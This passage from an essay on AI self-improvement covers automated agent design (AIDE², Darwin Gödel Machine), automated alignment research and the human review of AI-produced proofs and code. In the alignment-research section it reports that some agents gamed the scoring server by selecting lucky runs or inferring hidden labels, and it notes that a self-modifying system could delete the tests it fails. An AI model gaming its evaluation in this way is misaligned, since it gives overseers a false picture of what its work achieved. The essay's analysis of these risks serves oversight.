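| MLE-Bench, machine learning contests | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine learning research | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

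The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent, but its lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. The final and human-built agents are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and on ALE-Bench the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down version that AIDE² started from. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task, but it comes from three runs on that single task.

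The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different one on its best solution so far. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the held-out benchmarks. When cost limits a run, shorter prompts allow more attempts.

Other additions had no effect. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Code that has no effect can survive this kind of selection if it does no harm, which makes the agents harder to understand after many rounds.

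Srikanth and colleagues also checked for false gains in speeding up kernels, which was not one of the selection tasks. They counted a speedup as false if the kernel crashed when used to train a real model, or if less than half of the speedup remained there. The share of false speedups fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The fall from 55% is more convincing than the final agent's lead over the human-built one, which is only three kernels out of 38.

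### Giving the old and new improvers equal budgets

None of these scores shows whether the final agent is better at improving agents. The direct test is the one suggested earlier for the Darwin Gödel Machine, with the same starting system and budget for the old and new improvers. If G(I) is the average gain that improver I produces on tasks it has not seen, recursion requires

G(new) > G(old)

Every improver has to start from the same system because a poor system is easier to improve than a good one. The budget should cover testing changes as well as proposing them, or an improver could win just by trying more changes. Each improver also needs several runs because luck affects every search.

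Even if the new improver wins, progress may not accelerate. Weco's scale of self-improvement, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes it, lists the two separately. At Level 1, self-improvement is a better use of money than human engineering. At Level 2, the improved agent is also a better improver. At Level 3, progress keeps getting faster on the same budget. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE².

Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of this test, which they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had two outer agents try to improve it, each in three runs of 50 steps. The outer agents were that same agent, working on its own code, and the human-built outer agent from the original run.

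The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent after about 40. That could mean the self-improved agent was a faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. The grades also came from the tasks used for selection, not from unseen tasks.

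A conclusive test would require many long runs. If the true difference between two improvers equaled the standard deviation between runs, it would take about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. A difference half that size would take about 63 runs of each. At the original run's pace, 50 steps take about four days.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a different control. Zhang and colleagues ran another 80 rounds in which the original agent made every edit, so the coding agents could improve but the agent editing them could not. That version reached 39% on SWE-bench and 28% on Polyglot, compared with 50% and 38% for the full system. About a third of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with about half in the full system.

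This is fairly good evidence that the later agents were better at making improvements. The Polyglot difference looks too large to be luck, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the two versions may have differed in cost even though they ran for the same number of rounds, and Zhang and colleagues measured both on the tasks used for selection.

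An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well it improves other agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore selects agents by how well their descendants perform. It would select a mediocre coder that tends to produce excellent successors over a strong coder whose successors keep breaking.

The best evidence of an improver working on unfamiliar tasks comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents could not edit it. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. The hyperagents developed methods such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had helped.

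Improvers developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better graders when applied to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. A further comparison found that nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that had learned the earlier tasks.

That is evidence of recursion, because the skill at making improvements carried over. But the first hyperagents were deliberately simple, which left plenty of easy gains, and their underlying language models never changed. *Hyperagents* concludes that the experiments do not establish accelerating improvement.

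### Newer Claude models on the same speed test

Anthropic has compared Claude models over a longer period by testing how much they can speed up a small model's training code. The speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. Comparing the models is more useful, because they all had the same goal and started with the same code. On this task, later Claude models improved the code far more than earlier ones.

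However, the test does not show what made them better. Anthropic's researchers built Mythos Preview with new training methods, data and computing power, as well as help from Claude, rather than by feeding Opus 4's speedups back into the system. The change from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview was very large, but the test gives little information about how much of it Claude was responsible for. In AIDE², the loop itself makes every change to the agent, so the cause is much clearer, but the changes are smaller.

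Speeding up code is also unusually easy to score, and the goal is set in advance. In the same company's study of automated alignment research, agents also had to come up with the ideas.

### Automated alignment research

Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* whether AI agents could find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Alignment researchers use this problem as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the stronger one was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

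The score measured how much of the gap between teacher and student a method recovered:

(trained student − teacher) / (best student − teacher)

Here the best student is the same model trained on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best student 80%, a method that brought the student to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent could propose ideas, train models and analyse the results in its own isolated environment, and the agents shared findings and code.

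One of their methods, which recovered 75%, compared the teacher's labels with the student's internal representation of each example. It treated labels as more trustworthy when similar examples had similar labels, and trained the student on only the more trustworthy half. Several of the agents' research directions worked even though Wen and colleagues had expected them to fail.

People chose the question, the models and the scoring, and gave each agent a different, loosely defined direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered well under 97% of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps also hurt, because the agents could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a larger one.

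The comparison also did not give the researchers and the agents equal resources. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in 112 hours. They were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the server that scored them, and some used this to select lucky runs or work out the hidden labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score, but repeated honest submissions can also inflate the best result.

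Results on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had learned. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

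Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the range of chance, so the large result on small models did not carry over in this test. (Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models.) Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's own judgements was too simple, so a better version might still work.

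A follow-up in August 2026 had more success with larger models. Anthropic gave Claude ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception and flattery, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score it closed. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Claude could keep testing and revising, and made more than 150 attempts in one run. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20%.

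The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had experimented on. In the test most relevant to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

Here an AI system helps train a more capable one, which is much closer to Anthropic's idea of a model building its successor. The training used only about 2,000 examples. But Claude was optimising for public benchmarks, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. A more honest model also would not necessarily be better at finding the next improvement.

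### Why gains flatten when the score stays fixed

Most of these systems try to improve their score on a measure that they cannot change. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of improvement as convergent, meaning that it eventually settles down. For example, once a median function passes every test, the tests can't show whether one passing version is better than another. Passing versions can still differ in speed, but the hardware limits how fast the function can run.

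Progress usually slows before it reaches such a limit. If the improver doesn't get better, the hundredth proposal has only about a 1% chance of beating all the earlier ones, even if it is as good on average as the first. A better improver can raise that chance, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

Small gains also take many attempts to detect. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks. Reliably showing that a new version solves 60% takes about 400 attempts by each version, and showing that it solves 51% takes about 39,000. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed somewhat. With too few attempts, the loop will accept some versions that scored higher only by chance and reject some that were slightly better. In AIDE², each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite, so one such mistake can misdirect the rest of the search.

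Changing how the system is scored can restart progress. Somebody could add tests of the median function on very large lists, or replace an easy coding benchmark with a harder one. If the system can make these changes itself, it no longer has to wait for people to write new tests, but it could also delete the tests it fails. Even legitimate changes make progress hard to measure, because 60% on a harder test may be a better result than 80% on the easier one it replaced.

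The Red Queen Gödel Machine deals with this by changing its evaluator only between phases. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that keeping the evaluator fixed during each phase lets the system compare agents fairly. When a phase ends, a new evaluator can take over if it does better on trusted examples with known answers, and the system then discards the old evaluator's scores. Papers written by its agents had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times as high, but the reviewers were also AI agents, so human experts might not see the same improvement.

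The trusted examples still provide a fixed score, but for the evaluator instead of the agent. There have to be many of them, and they have to be correct. Showing that a new evaluator is right 92% of the time when the old one was right 90% takes about 3,200 examples for each evaluator, or fewer if both grade the same examples. For mathematics, a proof checker might supply many of the examples. For scientific papers, people would have to do much of the grading, and they would need harder examples once the evaluators got nearly all of the existing ones right.

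An agent can also change its score without formal permission. In AIDE², the scoring program for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a repair, and it seems to have been one. But the agent's own code had still changed how the agent was graded, and somebody has to read such a change to find out whether it is a repair or a way of cheating.

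## What people still specify, choose and review

Somebody had to read AIDE²'s change to its scoring program before anyone could call it a repair. Even when a loop otherwise runs by itself, people still choose the problem, define what counts as solving it, decide whether to accept a result, work out what it means and act on it, though AI systems already do part of each job.

### Choosing the problem

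Somebody has to ask a question before a checker can score an answer. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into two problems, telling whether a piece of research succeeded and deciding what deserves checking. A better checker makes the first easier but doesn't help with the second. For example, tests for a median function can't show that the customer needed an average instead.

When attempts are cheap, choosing which problems to try can matter less. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even if every failed attempt had also cost $1,000, trying the whole list would have cost about $4 million, so OpenAI had little need to guess which problems the model could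 solve.

Experts might have guessed badly anyway. One of the model's later results was a lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

But mathematicians had already written those problems down and decided that they mattered. Most research has no such list, and a single experiment can occupy a laboratory or a cluster of chips for weeks, so someone has to discard the bad plans first.

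Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can do that. They drew the 1,099 research plans mentioned earlier from 35,209 conference papers. They kept plans whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness, dropped those with middling scores and removed the results. By the reviewers' scores, 641 of the plans were sound and 458 unsound. Twelve models judged whether each proposed experiment could test its hypothesis.

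On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the unsound ones. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by only 91.8/74.0, or 1.24, compared with 47.5 for the test suite in the median example. If half of all plans are sound, 55% of the approved plans will be sound.

Telling the models to reject anything not clearly strong cut false accepts to 19.9%, but the models approved only 36.2% of the sound plans. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 plans. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the stricter instruction best, approving 66% of sound plans and 28% of unsound ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by only 2.4.

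The reviewers had seen complete papers, so good results may have made them more lenient about the methods. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues paired 100 sound plans with experiments unrelated to their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

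The strongest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so the newest ones might do better. Soundness is also only one consideration in choosing an experiment, because a sound experiment can still answer a question that doesn't matter.

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models make a smaller choice, the next step in an investigation already under way. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 when the researcher took a detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

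The sample included only moments where the person had chosen badly, so even an average suggestion had a good chance of winning. These figures therefore do not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Suppose both rates hold for Mythos Preview, and that a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours. The model would then win

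0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24%. The model would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours.

The judge also knew only how the person's approach turned out, since nobody tried the model's suggestions. The improvement between models is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. A model that is right when its user is wrong can be very useful as a second opinion, provided the user can recognize those moments.

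### Saying what counts as a correct result

A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, but the statement it proves may not be the one people had in mind. Suppose a customer wants the median of an even-length list to be the average of the two middle entries, but the specification requires only that at least half of the entries are no larger than the output and at least half are no smaller. For the list 4, 1, 3, 2, every number from 2 to 3 meets both conditions. A function that returns the lower of the two middle entries satisfies the specification for every such list, and a proof checker will confirm this, even though the function returns 2 here and the customer wanted 2.5.

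A statement can also be true only because no case can meet its assumptions. If it assumes a list that is both empty and ten entries long, any conclusion follows. The proof is valid, but the customer learns nothing about the function from it.

Good audits separate the theorem statement from the proof so that a person has little to read. *ArtificialTheorems*, a Lean project described in *Updates* (2026), keeps the theorem statements in their own folder, and Comparator and a similar program check the proofs against them. Lean's public leaderboard divides the work similarly, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checking of the solutions. In *Clawristotle*, a project in which agents write formal proofs, a person picks the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement.

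How much people must specify and review depends on the subject. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes proving properties of a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. A theorem may take up a few lines, but a full protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Claude also built a document that showed the Lean code beside the English statements, which made them faster to compare.

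When a trusted formal statement of a theorem already exists, a program can check that the statement proved matches it. Anthropic had a team of agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, and a comparison program confirmed that they had proved the version in Mathlib. New theorems have no reference version. A model can translate one from English, but Lean accepts any well-formed statement, even if it isn't the intended one, so substantially more translations compile than are correct.

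### The statements behind the November 2026 proofs

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. VP contains the polynomials for which this number grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the determinant of a table of numbers. The permanent, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, belongs to the wider class VNP. The conjecture is that the permanent is not in VP.

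A careless definition would make the theorem trivial. Both classes admit only polynomials whose highest power stays moderate as the problem grows. If someone left that condition out of the definition of VP, the class would include polynomials made by repeatedly squaring x, and thirty squarings already give a power above a billion. VNP excludes such powers, so the two classes would differ for a reason that has nothing to do with the permanent. Lean would accept a short proof of this difference under the label VP ≠ VNP.

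The actual results cannot be trivial in this way because they are about the permanent itself. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n permanent needs at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power of n, such as n^k, equals exp(k × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k × log n for every k, no fixed power is enough.

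The choice of number system also matters. In some systems, adding a number is the same as subtracting it, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives the title of Anthropic's paper as "VP ≠ VNP over every field", which includes those systems. In those systems, the theorem has to rest on a polynomial other than the permanent, and an auditor has to read that case separately. The Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Lean checks the reasoning in all of them, which leaves people to check the final statement and the definitions it uses.

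A day later, OpenAI released its proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, read the formal statement and found it short and clear. The statement defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires every output to match the matrix product exactly.

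The theorem in the paper covers slightly more than the formal statement, which includes neither division nor the exact count. In the paper's version, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upwards. For two 100-by-100 matrices, that is 15,812. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot change it over infinite number systems. But someone who needs the exact count has to rely on the written proof.

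A larger mismatch appeared in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covered a weaker theorem than the one the company had announced. Anthropic's paper says that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

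Using models to compare formal statements with the original problems is reasonable, but it reintroduces a learned judge into a process that Lean had made almost error-free. Copies of the model that wrote a statement may well misread the problem in the same way. Of OpenAI's 372 October results, 42% had complete Lean proofs, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

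### Accepting the result

In mathematics, a sound proof checker has largely replaced human review as the way to accept a proof. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had yet gone through all of Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof when the company released it. Outsiders can repeat the automated check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the matrix proof from scratch and running it through two separate checkers, both of which accepted it.

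Software is harder to accept automatically because tests cover only part of what users want. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers could accept a patch or ask for changes, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

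The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of those, so a rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for the same benchmark, they found that about a fifth of passing patches were wrong, so the maintainers probably rejected many patches for reasons other than correctness. A project could turn some of its conventions into automatic checks, but it is hard to test whether the next programmer will understand a function.

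The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The models are also old, and newer ones may have fewer patches rejected for poor code quality, since that is mainly what improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a strong reason to automate it. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, but people still have to review the extra lines.

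Claude now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all passed the company's existing checks, so catching a third of them is an improvement on what people did alone. Even so, if harmful bugs grew in proportion to lines of code, eight times the code with a third of the bugs removed would produce about 5.3 times as many incidents.

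Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. This matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug without saving people any time.

### Reading every change or reading a sample

People can review every change before it takes effect, or let changes through and audit a sample. Reviewing every change can stop individual errors, while auditing a sample mostly measures how common errors are, because reviewers never see most of the changes.

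Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, ten of them bad, and a reviewer notices 80% of the bad changes he reads. If each review costs $50, reading everything costs $50,000 and leaves about two bad changes. Auditing 50 at random costs $2,500 and leaves about 9.6. The full review removes 7.6 more bad changes for an extra $47,500, or $6,250 each, so it is worth the money if a bad change does more than $6,250 of damage.

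An audit is much better at detecting a problem with the agent. If the share of bad changes rose from 1% to 10%, the same audit of 50 would find at least one bad change about 98% of the time. The company could then stop the agent and undo its recent work, so sampling suits changes that are easy to reverse. It is a poor safeguard for a change that deletes customers' data or gives an agent new permissions.

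With an automated reviewer, people can read only the changes it flags, the changes that touch a sensitive part of the program, and a random sample of the rest. They need the random sample because the automated reviewer may consistently miss some kinds of bugs.

At Anthropic, people correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude itself made that assessment. Fewer corrections usually mean better work, but they can also mean that people are watching less closely. Planting a few known errors in the work would help distinguish the two, because the company could see how many its reviewers still catch.

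### Making sense of a result

A valid proof can be nearly impossible to read. One of OpenAI's October results settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, describes the paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help (Aaronson, 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*). She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from all over the paper.

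People have since rewritten some of the machine proofs. On October 2, OpenAI released its faster method for multiplying matrices, which reaches exponent 9/4. By October 27, Shpilka (2026) had published an explanation and an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier lists several other follow-ups. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system. They also showed that this type of argument can't go below 9/4, so other researchers need not spend time refining it.

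In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network. Aaronson's post on VP ≠ VNP quotes them as saying that AI supplied the main ideas. They verified those ideas and then simplified the argument.

A proof checker doesn't help with any of this, because it accepts both clear and obscure proofs of the same theorem. It also can't identify which of a paper's thousands of proved steps matters most. On the way to its matrix result, OpenAI's model proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a constant amount of work per item. This was the first such result for a natural problem of that sort, but nobody at OpenAI noticed it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication.

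Recognising it took some translation, because the formal theorem was about tensor networks, a kind of diagram for calculations, while the famous open question was about Boolean circuits, the standard model of computer hardware. Go Check Yourself formalised the missing link between the two in Lean. It also showed that networks of moderate size can do the list test, so the theorem is not true merely because it covers nothing.

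A model could probably have found the connection if someone had asked it to look for famous problems that the proof settled. Models already help people read these papers, and with enough prompting they may write good explanations themselves. Whether people need to understand a result also depends on its use. A faster program for training a model saves the same amount of money whether or not anyone knows why it is faster. The explanation matters much more for a new training method meant to make a model honest, because someone has to judge whether the method will still work on the next model.

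### Acting on it

Finding a security flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. The limit on defence then became how fast people could patch them.

Patching is difficult partly because a patch is harder to check than a flaw. Rerunning the attack after the patch shows only that this particular attack no longer works, and the patch may break something that users depend on. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to decide whether to take those risks, and then every user has to install the new version.

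AI can do much more when one organisation controls the whole process. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic owned the code, could count the errors before and after, and could undo a bad fix without asking anyone. An open-source project with two maintainers and a million users might be able to undo a bad fix, but it lacks the other advantages.

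### Judgement as the last bottleneck or as one more skill

Some people expect judgement to remain the bottleneck after AI has automated everything else, an objection Anthropic raises to its own forecast. Choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and it is unclear whether current training methods can teach this. The training described earlier depends on thousands of scored attempts, but a choice of research direction may take years to produce results, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have led to.

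Anthropic leans towards the other view, that research taste is another skill that models lack at first and then learn. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once failed at. The rise from 51% to 64% on the detours fits this view. Sessions like these could also provide training data, since a company with thousands of recorded investigations can see which steps led to progress without waiting years.

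The evidence that models can choose well is stronger for small choices than for large ones. Choosing the next step in debugging gets a result within hours, so it resembles the tasks on which models have improved quickly. SoundnessBench tested models' judgment of whole plans, and they did little better than they would have by approving almost everything. Neither test involved choosing a research programme, and a company would have only a few dozen past programmes to learn from.

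Anthropic also argues that progress can speed up even if models never acquire taste. Most advances in AI come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and Claude already does much of that work, so each researcher can direct far more of it than before. This is plausible, but it also makes a bad decision more serious, because a researcher who picks the wrong direction now sends a whole team of agents along it.

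## Whether automated checking speeds up AI research as a whole

A researcher who directs a team of agents gets through more work, but the company's models don't necessarily improve faster, because the agents may speed up steps that weren't holding the research back. The overall gain depends on how much of the work still runs at human speed.

### The part of the work that stays slow

Suppose a share u of a research project stays at human speed and the rest runs k times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes u + (1 − u)/k years, so the total speed-up is

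1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

This example uses k = 52 as the speed-up on the automated work. That is Claude Mythos Preview's result on Anthropic's speed test, used here only as a convenient large number. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed (u = 0.1), the whole project goes 8.5 times faster. If three tenths does, it goes 3.2 times faster. The project goes twice as fast when u is about 0.49.

Once the automated tasks run this fast, speeding them up further barely helps. With u at 0.3, even an infinite k would raise the total speedup only from 3.2 to 3.3, whereas lowering u to 0.2 would raise it to 4.6. A company in that position gains much more from automating a new kind of task than from improving the checker for a task it has already automated.

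Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel. Research is less rigid than a program, since u falls as models take over more tasks. Experiments also need chips, and if a cluster is already full, ten times as many ideas don't produce ten times as many results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) names computing power as a constraint that may become more important as others ease.

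The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, they can build five quick prototypes instead of spending a week deciding which one to build. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, considers what this implies about Anthropic, whose staff each merge eight times as much code per day as they used to.

Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, total output could at most double, and so could the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests either that researchers are using extra code in place of other work, or that much of the new code is of little use. In a common economic model that allows such substitution, output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then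 gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. But he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, despite Anthropic's own caveat about counting lines, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Asking people directly gives similar numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR expects the increase in speed to overstate the increase in value, and has some doubts about the size of both.

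Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's early 2025 experiment found that developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but said its new data was very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and its time measurements were unreliable for people running several agents at once.

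### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

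The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

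Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The recent internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate. Taken literally, METR's guess attributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 to AI, so the rate without AI's help would be 1.18 times the old one. AI assistance would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

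All of this applies to well-specified tasks, which are mostly the ones with good checkers. It is uncertain how far the gains carry over to work that nobody can score automatically. The same uncertainty applies to training on answers that passed.

Outsiders also can't check the most important step. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can examine the index and debate the trend lines, but must rely on METR's account of the reasons behind the 80%.

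The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

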